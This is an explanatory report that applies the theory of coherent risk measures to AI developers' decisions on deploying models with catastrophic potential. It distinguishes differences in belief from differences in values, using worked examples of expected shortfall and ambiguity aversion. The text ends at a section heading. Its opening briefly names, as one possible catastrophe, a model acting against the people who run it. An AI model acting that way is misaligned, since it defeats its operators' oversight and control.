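# Coherent risk measures and AI developers' disagreement about catastrophic risk: values or beliefs?

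## The question and the terms it needs

A company that has trained a powerful AI model has to decide whether to deploy it, which means letting customers or the public use it. Deployment is likely to bring revenue, useful work for users, and experience of how the model behaves in practice. It may also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for instance if criminals use the model to attack hospitals and power grids, or if the model acts against the people who run it. Developers who face similar evidence disagree about how much of that risk to accept. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or they may agree on the likelihood but differ in how much they want to avoid it.

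Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out the theory of coherent risk measures in 1999 for financial positions. In this theory, a cautious agent acts as if it had shifted probability towards the worst outcomes, which gives us a way to describe AI developers' disagreement about catastrophic risk. Applying the theory to AI developers is largely new, and its usefulness here depends heavily on whether it can distinguish differences in values from differences in beliefs.

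### One set of results, two decisions

Two decisions in spring 2026 come close to a natural example. In April, the American AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave a small number of partners access for defensive work. At about the same time, its rival OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "High" but below "Critical", the level at which a model could build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards for the launch.

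The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on the same 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

So the companies did not face the same evidence. Anthropic had the stronger model, which might be the only reason their decisions differed. Fear of catastrophe also does not explain Anthropic's choice in any simple way, because the company judged catastrophic risks low and said its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic also withheld the model only temporarily, opening it to the public with some safeguards in June (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI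 model to public*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put the delay at four months (Constantin, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, 2026).

A cleaner example has to be hypothetical. Suppose two developers own identical models and see the same result, 6 successes in 10 attempts. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, the attacker starts with some access, and AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't establish how well the skill would carry over to defended systems. One developer thinks most real targets have staff and software that would catch the model, and deploys it. The other thinks thousands of clinics and water companies are about as exposed as the simulated networks, and holds back. Both understand the result, but they disagree about how well real targets are defended. They could also agree on the exact probability of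 a disaster and still decide differently, because one of them will not accept that risk for a good year's revenue.

### Belief, stakes, risk attitude, tail risk and ambiguity

In this report, a *belief* is the probability an agent assigns to an outcome, apart from how much the agent minds it. A commuter who thinks there is a one in five chance that her train will be late has a belief, whether or not lateness would bother her. The *stakes* are what an agent stands to gain or lose in each outcome, as the agent values them. Two passengers who miss the same flight have different stakes if one loses an afternoon and the other misses his daughter's wedding.

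*Expected value* combines the two by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a concert promoter can book a park or a hall. The park earns £10,000 if the evening is dry and loses £30,000 if it rains, and she puts the chance of rain at 10%. The expected value of the park is 0.9 × £10,000 − 0.1 × £30,000, or £6,000. The hall earns £5,000 whatever the weather. She should book the park if she goes by expected value.

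The answer depends on how likely she thinks rain is. The park and the hall are equally good at a 12.5% chance of rain, and the hall is better above that, so a colleague who shares her stakes and puts the chance at 15% should book the hall.

The promoter might also accept the 10% figure, do the sum correctly and book the hall anyway. Doing so requires a *risk attitude*, which is how much extra weight an agent gives to bad outcomes whose probabilities it knows. Someone who won't stake £100 to win £110 on a fair coin toss usually has one. Expected value excludes risk attitude because it weights each outcome only by its probability.

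*Tail risk* is the risk of rare outcomes with very large losses. For example, most families never have a house fire, but a family that does can lose everything it owns. If holding back always yields zero, and deployment gains an amount G when things go well and loses an amount L in a catastrophe, then expected value favours deployment only while the probability of catastrophe is below G / (G + L). If the loss is a thousand times the gain, that threshold is about one in a thousand. A developer cannot tell from ten or even a hundred attempts at a simulated network whether the probability is below such a threshold.

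That leaves *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A driver new to a mountain road may have no idea whether ice closes the pass one winter day in ten or one in two. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief whose title borrows the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, illustrates the point with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. How likely is a star? If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, 1/3. If you count only the star you have seen, 1/6. If every hidden face might have one, as much as 4/6. The roll is ordinary randomness, and what the hidden faces look like is plain ignorance. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk, where no run of past catastrophes exists to learn from. (Lohn calls the 1/6 a "Belief", a technical term from the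 mathematics of evidence. Here a belief is always a probability.)

### When a different belief is a mistaken one

A *mistaken belief* is a probability that the available evidence does not support. Two people can assign different probabilities without either being mistaken. If one person says 1/3 for the die and another says 1/2 because they guessed differently about its hidden faces, nothing either has seen rules out the other's answer. We can tell without rolling the die that a third person who says 5/6 is mistaken, because two faces are certainly blank.

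Philosophers dispute how far people can differ without either being at fault. Some hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one probability, so two people who share all their evidence and still differ cannot both be right. Others allow a range of probabilities. This second view looks more natural as ignorance grows, and Lohn shows how wide the range could be. A person's view can be divided into certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to one. One person might hold these at 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and another at 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both see an equally strong case for catastrophe. Lohn turns each view into a probability by dividing the certainty for catastrophe by the sum of the certainties for and against it. This gives 0.001 for the first person and 0.25 for the second, a 250-fold gap that matches one between real groups of forecasters.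 The gap comes entirely from the two people's different certainty that catastrophe will not come and the different amounts of ignorance they admit. The example shows that the arithmetic allows such a case, but Lohn does not claim that the real forecasters reason this way.

It is hard to show that an estimate of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is mistaken, because the absence of the event is poor evidence. Suppose one developer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe had a 99.9% chance of happening on the first estimate and a 99% chance on the second, so it only slightly favours the first. It would take about 77 such years to shift the odds between them by a factor of two, and the technology will change in that time. A catastrophe would not prove the lower estimate wrong either, since things with a probability of 1 in 1,000 do sometimes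 happen.

A better way to find mistakes in an estimate is to check whether it is consistent and whether the evidence supports the claims it rests on. A forecaster who gives a higher probability to catastrophe by 2030 than to catastrophe by 2040 has made a logical error, because any catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2040. Evidence for a claim can also change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. A developer who judged the danger remote in November because of the eight-month figure had reasonable support for that step. By the following summer the newer results had been published, so a developer who still relied on that figure would be mistaken, even if both developers gave the same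 probability of catastrophe.

It is also a sign of a mistake if a developer said that a certain test result would change its estimate, but the estimate stayed the same when that result came in. Either the earlier statement or the current estimate then needs an explanation. A poor record of forecasting related questions that can be checked, such as when models will reach a given level of skill, is weaker evidence. It gives a reason to distrust the forecaster but doesn't show that this estimate is wrong. Disagreeing with the majority is not evidence of a mistake unless the majority knows something the dissenter has ignored.

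### Why it matters which one divides them

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes one of his examples, in which a mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous. The son agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. More injury statistics would help settle their disagreement if he thought the game was safe, but not when he already accepts the dangers.

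In *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, Robert and Zeckhauser (2011) divide policy disputes in the same way, into disagreements about how the world works and disagreements about values. People who disagree about how the world works can agree on what to investigate next, while those who disagree about values can look for a compromise that leaves both sides better off, even if neither persuades the other. AI developers would investigate by running shared tests, giving outside evaluators access and agreeing in advance on which results should count. They might compromise by staging a release, or by promising to wait if a competitor waits too.

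When bargaining fails, someone with authority can decide without developers agreeing on either the probabilities or the values. In June 2026, for example, the US government released Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

Developers who mistake a clash of values for a factual dispute will commission test after test without resolving their disagreement. The opposite error may be worse. Robert and Zeckhauser point out that people who suspect a difference in values share information less readily, so two parties who want the same thing can stay divided only because each has facts the other lacks.

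The remedies are harder to separate than the categories. Stevenson thought that most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement and that each affects the other, because people come to believe what they would like to be true and new facts change what they want. It is also unclear where risk attitude belongs. In Robert and Zeckhauser's scheme, disagreements about the world concern what to include in the analysis, which mechanisms operate and how large the effects are, while disagreements about values concern who counts, what counts and how much. A reluctance to gamble at known odds does not fit easily into any of these, and whether it is a value at all is a separate question.

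### What each kind of evidence could show

A mathematical proof can establish what is knowable from choices, but not what a particular developer believes. If two explanations are proven to predict the same choice in every situation of a certain kind, observing those choices cannot distinguish them, though the proof may also show what extra information would.

Experimenters can hold beliefs constant. When everyone can see that an urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, people who bet differently on the draw are unlikely to disagree about the odds, so the difference must come mostly from their attitudes or their stakes. Hiding the mixture introduces ambiguity. But these experiments involve small sums and subjects who rarely run AI companies, and they can't reproduce a catastrophe.

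Conduct can be measured on a scale, such as revenue given up, and when a developer forgoes months of revenue, its caution is hard to dismiss as talk. But the same conduct can come from different beliefs or different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stevenson on a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice, perhaps because he thinks the move is strong, or perhaps because he is being kind. With AI developers, an observer must also allow for the influence of investors, rivals, the law and, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, differences between the models themselves.

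Forecasts reflect beliefs more directly than decisions do, because a forecaster can state a probability without deciding anything. If people who would deploy and people who would hold back gave the same probabilities, differences in belief would be a poor explanation of their disagreement, but they would be a good candidate, though not yet the only one, if the probabilities were far apart. Lohn notes that an expert who says 25% may mean a probability or the strength of the evidence, and that an analyst cannot tell which without asking.

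Surveys and recorded debates show the reasons people give for disagreeing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts designed to find out why they disagree, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments in recorded debates by whether the speakers differ over causes, predictions, definitions or evaluations. This material is the most direct evidence of what people think they are arguing about, but it is also the easiest for them to shape for an audience. Robert and Zeckhauser observe that advocates often present a difference in values as a difference over data or models, because people seldom give up their values under argument. A debate conducted entirely in factual claims is therefore weaker evidence of a factual dispute than it looks, especially when one of the speakers sells AI models.

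## Coherent risk measures and the probabilities they imply

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked how much money a trader should have to set aside before holding something whose future worth is uncertain. If it turns out badly, someone else may have to pay, such as a government that rescues failing banks or a clearing house that has promised to complete every trade.

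Their answer consists of a definition, four axioms and a theorem. The theorem matters most here because it lets us restate any rule that satisfies the axioms as a statement about probabilities. Artzner and colleagues were writing about margin accounts and bank capital. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on coherent measures to study fleets of AI agents in finance, not a company's decision to deploy.

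### Acceptable positions and the capital they need

A *position* is a list of what its holder ends up with in each possible outcome. Suppose that deploying an AI model yields +10 if all goes well and −500 in a catastrophe, in whatever unit the developer uses, and that holding back yields 0 either way. Deployment is then the position (+10, −500). The loss in a real catastrophe could be far more than fifty times the gain, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

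In the 1999 theory, a supervisor, such as a regulator, a clearing house or the manager of a trading room, sorts positions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Artzner and colleagues place four conditions on the *acceptance set*, the set of acceptable positions. It must include every position that never loses money and exclude every position that loses money in every outcome. It must be *convex*, meaning that if two positions are acceptable, so is any mixture of them, such as half of each. Finally, any positive multiple of an acceptable position must also be acceptable, which Artzner and colleagues concede is a less natural demand.

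The risk of a position is then the smallest sum of money that makes it acceptable. Writing ρ for risk and X for the position, and ignoring interest:

ρ(X) = the smallest m for which X + m is acceptable.

A supervisor who accepts only positions that cannot lose would ask for 500 before allowing the deployment. Another supervisor might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and accept any position whose expected value is zero or more. The expected value of deployment is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500, or 4.9, so this supervisor would let the holder take 4.9 out, which means the risk is −4.9.

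Reversing the sign of a risk measure gives a value. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) describe their theory as a risk-adjusted valuation in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*. This description suits AI developers better than one in terms of capital, because no reserve of money can undo a catastrophe and a developer is often its own supervisor. Holding back has a value of zero, so the developer deploys if the value of deployment is above zero.

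### The four axioms

Artzner and colleagues call a risk measure *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms.

*Translation invariance* means that adding a sure sum of money lowers the risk by exactly that sum:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.

If a trader's position needs £30,000 of capital and she adds £10,000 in cash, it still needs £20,000. We can read risk as an amount of money because adding cash reduces it by the same amount, which would not be true of a score from one to ten.

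*Subadditivity* means that two positions held together need no more capital than they need apart:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Artzner and colleagues sum this up as "a merger does not create extra risk". Without this axiom, a trader could lower her margin by opening two accounts, and a bank could lower its capital requirement by splitting into two companies, even though the danger to everyone else would not change. The axiom also lets a head office that cannot model the whole firm at once add up the figures from each trading desk and know that the total is enough.

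*Positive homogeneity* means that risk grows in proportion to size:

ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ of zero or more.

Subadditivity already guarantees that doubling a position at most doubles its risk, and positive homogeneity adds that the risk at least doubles. Artzner and colleagues defend this by pointing to cases where no positions offset each other, in particular because a government doesn't stop many firms from all taking the same position. They recognise that a very large holding can be hard to sell, but they would count that difficulty among the position's outcomes rather than change the axiom. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) calls the axiom questionable because it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any size. This objection is stronger when the loss is a catastrophe.

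*Monotonicity* means that a position which pays at least as much in every outcome is no riskier:

if X ≥ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

A common way of measuring risk can count a position as risky even when it cannot lose money. Many investors measure risk by subtracting the average return from the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose one of them gets a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with a probability of 1%. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 9.9, so the formula gives a risk of about 8.9, and the investor would need to put up capital to hold the ticket. This happens because the formula treats surprising gains as being as bad as surprising losses.

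Very different risk measures satisfy the axioms. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that plain expected value does, and so does judging a position by its worst possible outcome. Two developers can therefore both be coherent and disagree about almost every deployment. Some specialists still regard the axioms as close to the meaning of "risk". In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche say that talking about a non-coherent measure of risk is as useless and dangerous as talking about a non-coherent measure of temperature.

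### Why value at risk fails

They were criticizing *value at risk*, for years the standard measure in banking. The user picks a probability, such as 1%, and a position's value at risk is the smallest amount of capital that reduces the probability of ending below zero to that level or lower.

Artzner and colleagues show the flaw in value at risk with two options on the same share. One pays its buyer 1,000 if the share price ends very high, and the other pays 1,000 if the price ends very low. Each event has a probability of 0.8%. A trader who sells two of the high-price options will owe 2,000 with a probability of 0.8%. Because this is below 1%, her value at risk at the 1% level does not include the debt, and she needs no capital. A trader who sells two of the low-price options needs none either. But a trader who sells one of each will owe 1,000 with a probability of 1.6%, which is above 1%,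 so he has to hold 1,000 minus what the buyers paid him.

All three traders have an expected payout of 16. The one who sold a mixture has the smallest maximum loss, yet he is the only one who needs capital. Half of one acceptable position plus half of another can therefore be unacceptable, so the acceptance set isn't convex. Artzner and colleagues consider this even worse than the failure of subadditivity.

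The example also shows a simpler fault, which is that value at risk doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold. If the trader with two high-price options had promised her buyers 2 million for the same price, her value at risk would be the same. Föllmer and Weber describe such losses as hidden behind the threshold. At the 1% level, a deployment with a 1% chance of catastrophe just passes, and it would still pass if the loss were 500,000 instead of 500.

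A rule that caps only the probability of disaster ignores how large the disaster would be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit is clear, and anyone can check an estimate against it. But two systems that raise the likelihood by the same permitted amount would both pass, even if one could cause damage just above the stated amount and the other a thousand times as much. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting several limits, with much lower permitted probabilities for much larger damage.

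Banking regulators have mostly replaced value at risk with expected shortfall for measuring market risk. The Basel Committee gives value at risk's poor measurement of tail risk as a reason for the change in *The market risk framework* (2019), which presents its revised international standards for banks. The committee's *Internal models approach* still requires value at risk for measuring the risk that a borrower will default.

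### Risk as the largest expected loss over a set of probabilities

The central result of the 1999 paper is Proposition 4.1. A risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a set of probability distributions, the *scenario set*, such that the risk of every position is its largest expected loss over that set:

ρ(X) = the maximum of E_Q[−X] over all Q in the scenario set,

where E_Q[−X] is the expected loss if the distribution Q is correct. (In some infinite sets no distribution quite reaches the maximum, and mathematicians then use the smallest number that none of the expected losses exceeds.)

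The concert promoter from the previous section earns £10,000 from booking the park if the evening is dry and loses £30,000 if it rains. Suppose three weather services put the chance of rain at 5%, 10% and 30%, and she takes these as her scenario set. Her expected result is a gain of £8,000 at 5%, a gain of £6,000 at 10%, and a loss of £2,000 at 30%. The risk of the park is therefore £2,000. Her *risk-adjusted probability* of rain is 30%, because she acts on the probability that gives the worst expected result for this booking.

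One half of the proof is to check that a worst expected loss always satisfies the axioms. Adding a sure sum m to a position lowers its expected loss by m under every distribution, so it lowers the worst one by m. Doubling a position doubles every expected loss, including the worst. If one position pays at least as much as another in every outcome, its expected loss is no larger under any distribution, so its worst expected loss is no larger either. Subadditivity holds because the distribution that is worst for X and Y together may not be the worst for X or Y alone. If we measure them separately, each is evaluated under its own worst distribution, so the two figures add up to at least the worst expected loss of X and Y together.

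The other half starts from a coherent measure and derives the distributions. Artzner and colleagues assume a finite number of outcomes, so each position can be pictured as a point with one coordinate for each outcome. Deployment, for example, is a point on a sheet of paper, 10 to the right of zero and 500 down. The axioms imply that the acceptable positions form a convex cone, a region without dents that spreads out from zero and includes every position that never loses.

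Any unacceptable position lies outside the cone, so a standard theorem about convex sets guarantees a straight boundary through zero with the whole cone on one side and that position strictly on the other. The boundary is a line when there are two outcomes and a *hyperplane* when there are more. It corresponds to a list of weights, one for each outcome. If we multiply each of a position's coordinates by its weight and add the results, the total is zero or more for every acceptable position and below zero for the unacceptable one.

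None of the weights can be negative. If one were, a position that gained something in that outcome and nothing in any other would have a negative total, even though it never loses and is therefore acceptable. We can therefore divide the weights by their sum to get a probability distribution. Under this distribution, the unacceptable position has an expected loss and no acceptable position does. We do the same for every unacceptable position and collect the distributions. A position is acceptable exactly when it has no expected loss under any of them, and the capital a position needs is the amount that covers its largest expected loss.

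The probabilities in this argument come from which positions the supervisor accepts, not from anyone's beliefs. Artzner and colleagues note that the mathematics was already in the statistician Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics, a field that deals with data whose distribution is not fully known.

They also give a working example, SPAN, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange developed to set margins. Its margin is the largest expected loss under sixteen distributions. Fourteen of these put all the probability on a single change in market conditions. The other two put 35% on an extreme price move, one up and one down, and 65% on no move. The 35% sets how much of an extreme loss the margin should cover. Neither the exchange nor a trader who pays the margin has to think that an extreme move has a 35% chance.

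Artzner and colleagues remark that the more scenarios a measure includes, the more conservative it is. This is because the measure takes a maximum over the scenarios, and adding to a set can't lower its maximum. But a new scenario raises the risk only if the expected loss under it is higher than under every scenario already in the set. If the promoter heard from a fourth weather service that put the chance of rain at 20%, the risk would stay the same, because she already acts on 30%. A fifth service that put it at 50% would raise the risk of the park from £2,000 to £10,000.

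### Aversion or doubt

The promoter could have the same scenario set for two different reasons. She might not know the chance of rain, and so prepare for the worst of the three competent forecasts. Or she might trust the 10% forecast completely but still refuse any booking that would lose money on average if the chance were 30%, because a washed-out concert would be so painful.

The 1999 paper permits both interpretations. Artzner and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows which outcomes are possible, but they allow that the probabilities may be unknown or disputed, which is ambiguity. They also say that the convexity of the acceptance set reflects the supervisor's risk aversion, an attitude that would make sense even if everyone knew the probabilities. They did not need to choose, because a clearing house only has to set the margin, and the margin is the same under either interpretation.

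Later mathematicians developed the two ideas separately. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) describes a risk-averse approach, which starts from one reference probability and replaces the expected value with a risk measure. It also describes a "distributionally robust" approach, which treats the true distribution as unknown and plans for the worst of a set of candidates. The two approaches are closely related mathematically, but their scenario sets can differ in which outcomes they allow. Every distribution in a risk-averse set gives zero probability to whatever the reference probability rules out, while a distributionally robust set may include distributions that give such an outcome a positive probability.

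Föllmer and Weber are less willing than Artzner and colleagues to use the term "risk aversion" here. In classical economics, a person is risk-averse if each extra pound matters less to her than the one before, which is a fact about how she values money. Föllmer and Weber instead interpret the convexity of a risk measure as an aversion to the risk of relying on the wrong probability model. Their interpretation connects the theory more closely to doubt, but an aversion of this kind is still an attitude towards doubt rather than a belief. It is harder to establish which of these lies behind a given decision than it might seem from the mathematics.

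### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* builds a scenario set from a single reference probability. The user chooses a level a, such as 25%, and averages the loss over the worst 25% of cases. Unlike value at risk, expected shortfall depends on how large those losses are.

Some care is needed when an outcome falls partly inside the worst 25% and partly outside it, as happens with deployment. If the reference probability of catastrophe is 1%, the worst 25% of cases consists of that 1% plus 24 of the 99 percentage points in which all goes well. The average result over these cases is

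(0.01 × (−500) + 0.24 × 10) / 0.25 = −10.4,

so the expected shortfall is 10.4.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a general formula that handles such splits. Let x be the lowest value for which the probability of ending at x or below is at least a. Then

expected shortfall = −(1/a) × (S + x × (a − p)),

where p is the probability of ending at x or below, and S is the sum of each result at or below x multiplied by its probability. In the deployment example x is +10, because ending at −500 has a probability of only 1%, which is well short of 25%. Every outcome is at or below +10, so p is 1 and S is 4.9. The term 10 × (0.25 − 1), or −7.5, removes the 75 percentage points of good results that don't belong in the worst quarter. That leaves −2.6, and dividing by 0.25 gives −10.4 again.

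Artzner and colleagues had proposed a similar measure that lacks this correction, the tail conditional expectation, which averages over every outcome at or below the cut-off without splitting any of them. For deployment, that includes every outcome, so the value is +4.9 and a developer using this measure would deploy. Using expected shortfall at the same level, the developer would hold back. Acerbi and Tasche show that the older measure is not always subadditive and can jump when the level changes slightly. Expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms whatever the distribution, and it changes smoothly with the level.

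Expected shortfall is coherent, so it must have a scenario set. Föllmer and Weber give this set as all the distributions in which no outcome has more than 1/a times its reference probability, where a is the level. At the 25% level, the limit is four times the reference probability, because averaging over the worst quarter discards the best 75% of the probability and multiplies the rest by four so that it adds up to one again. The probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to 4%, and the good outcome has the remaining 96%. No distribution in the set is worse for deployment, because none can give catastrophe more than 4%.

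At a given level, expected shortfall can raise an outcome's probability only up to a fixed multiple of the original, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Someone who is certain that a catastrophe cannot happen will give it no weight at any level, however cautious they are about everything else.

### Two developers who believe the same thing

Suppose developers A and B both believe that deployment carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and both face the stakes set out above. A is risk-neutral, which means that it goes by expected value. Its value for deployment is +4.9, and it deploys. B uses expected shortfall over the worst 25%. It acts on a 4% chance of catastrophe, so its value is

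0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 500 = −10.4,

and it holds back.

Deployment is worth exactly zero when the weight on catastrophe equals G / (G + L), the formula from the previous section, which here is 10 / 510, or about 1.96%. A's weight of 1% is below that and B's 4% is above it, so A favors deployment and B opposes it. Equivalently, for each unit it stands to gain if all goes well, A will accept a loss of up to 99 in a catastrophe, and B will accept a loss of up to 24. The potential loss from deployment is 50 times the potential gain.

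A is a special case of the same rule, because averaging over the worst 100% of cases is just taking the expected value. Between A and B there is a continuous scale:

| Share of worst cases averaged | Weight on catastrophe | Value of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (developer A) | 1% | +4.9 |
| 51% | 1.96% | 0 |
| 25% (developer B) | 4% | −10.4 |
| 2.5% | 40% | −194 |
| 1% | 100% | −500 |

A developer with these beliefs and stakes would hold back if it averaged over anything less than the worst 51% of cases, which doesn't require much caution. The 2.5% row uses the level that the Basel Committee requires of banks when they calculate capital for market risk. A developer that adopted it would treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as a 40% chance. That comparison shouldn't count as an argument for or against B's caution, since banks use the figure to decide how much capital to hold, not whether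 to trade.

B's value can also be read in the original way, as an amount of capital. If B could add a guaranteed 10.4 to both outcomes, its rule would make deployment just acceptable, even though that sum would cover only about a fiftieth of the loss. This is a sensible way for a bank to express risk, but its meaning is much less clear for a company whose model might disable hospitals.

B's forecast of a catastrophe is still 1%, the same as A's. B acts as if the probability were 4% when deciding whether to deploy, but not in every decision. At the 25% level, its scenario set includes every probability of catastrophe from 0% to 4%, and it judges each option by the probability that makes that option worst, which for deployment is 4%. An insurance policy that pays out only after a catastrophe, judged separately, is worst at 0%, so B would value the policy as if the catastrophe could not happen.

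## Why one choice can come from aversion, belief or stakes

An observer who sees only that B refuses to deploy can't tell why. B refuses because it averages over the worst quarter of cases, but another developer could refuse because it thinks a catastrophe is more likely, or because it has more to lose.

### Developers C and D

Developer C is risk-neutral, like A, but it believes that the chance of catastrophe is 4%. Its value for deployment is

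0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 500 = −10.4,

exactly the same as B's.

Developer D is risk-neutral too, and it agrees with A and B that the chance is 1%. But D counts each unit it gains or loses in the catastrophe 4.125 times. It might do so because it would have to compensate victims just as its revenue disappeared, so that every unit would matter more. Its value for deployment is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 4.125 × 500 = −10.725.

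This differs from C's figure only because D measures value on a slightly different scale. Write (g, c) for a position that pays g if all goes well and c in a catastrophe. C values it at 0.96g + 0.04c. D values it at 0.99g + 0.04125c, which is 1.03125 times C's value for any g and c. Multiplying every value by the same positive number changes neither their signs nor their order, so D accepts every bet that C accepts and ranks any two bets as C does. A sure unit is worth 1.03125 to D, so D would want 10.725 / 1.03125, or 10.4, sure units to make up for deploying, the same number as B and C.

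The multiplier is the ratio of the two odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, and 99 / 24 is 4.125. We could construct a developer like D for any belief strictly between 0% and 100%. For example, a developer that put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, but counted each unit in it a twenty-fourth as much, would also choose exactly as C does.

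Other people have good reason to care which of these developers they are dealing with. If C knows its model well, its refusal suggests that everyone else's 1% estimate may be too low. Refusals by B and D don't suggest this, because both agree with A about the probability.

### What a scenario set can represent

B's scenario set, which runs from a 0% to a 4% chance of catastrophe, determines how B values every bet on the two outcomes, but an agent could have this set for at least three reasons.

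B has it because of its *risk attitude*, since it trusts the 1% figure. The corresponding mathematical property is *law invariance*. A risk measure is law-invariant if it assigns the same risk to any two positions that give the same results with the same reference probabilities. Expected shortfall is law-invariant, so if a random number generator took 500 units from B one time in a hundred and paid it 10 the rest of the time, B would value that lottery at −10.4, just as it values deployment.

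Law invariance makes sense only for someone who trusts the reference probability. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, describe a manager who has plenty of data on property insurance claims but only a short price history for a stock. Even if the manager's model gives both the same distribution of losses, it would be unreasonable to insist that the two are equally risky, because the model may be wrong about the stock. Shen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires equal treatment only for positions that depend on events with well-established probabilities. This would include bets on a roulette wheel but not losses from an AI catastrophe.

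*Ambiguity aversion* could produce the same set. The standard example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version of it. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability assignment can explain both choices for someone who goes by expected value. Such a person would prefer red to blue only if they thought red more likely, and they would then also think "red or yellow" more likely than "blue or yellow". People who make both choices seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

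In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model, *maxmin expected utility*, that allows for such choices. The agent has a set of probability distributions and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = the minimum of E_π[u(f)] over all π in the set,

where f is the option, u(f) is the utility of its result and E_π is the expected value if π is correct. Suppose the prize is 10, utility equals money, and the agent thinks there could be anything from 0 to 60 blue marbles. Then the bet on red is worth 3.33 and the bet on blue is worth 0. "Red or yellow" is worth 3.33 and "blue or yellow" is worth 6.67. The model therefore predicts both of the popular choices.

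When utility is proportional to money, Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula is the formula for a coherent risk measure with the sign reversed. A developer might use expected value when the odds are known, but think the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0% to 4% and value each bet using the probability in that range that gives the lowest expected value. It would therefore value every bet on the two outcomes as B does.

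Even Ellsberg's choices may partly reflect belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. A developer that discounts a competitor's reassuring test results may be reasoning similarly.

The third possibility is *imprecise belief*. Some philosophers and statisticians represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone who thinks there is a 0.75 probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 may have no reason to choose 0.75 over 0.75001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

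The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such beliefs in terms of prices. An agent's *upper prevision* for a gamble is, roughly, the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. In *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2001) prove that coherent risk measures are a special case of upper previsions. Ignoring interest, the risk of a position is the upper prevision of that position with gains and losses swapped. They stress that this requires no underlying probability distribution. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) extend the connection by classifying all coherent risk measures according to the upper probabilities they imply. For B's measure, the upper probability of catastrophe is 4%.

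An agent with imprecise beliefs might refuse to deploy without being afraid. Suppose deployment is worth +10 if the probability of catastrophe is 0% and −10.4 if it is 4%. A developer whose belief is the whole range from 0% to 4% has no settled view on whether deploying is better than holding back, and it might hold back only because it was already doing so. This differs from thinking the two options equally good, because then adding one unit to both outcomes of deployment would make the developer prefer deploying. Here the addition only moves the range to between −9.4 and +11, so the developer is still undecided.

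These differences affect what would change a developer's mind. If outside researchers established beyond doubt that the probability was 1%, B would still hold back, but a developer that had held back because of ambiguity or imprecise belief would deploy, provided it was risk-neutral at known odds.

### Separating ambiguity from the attitude to it

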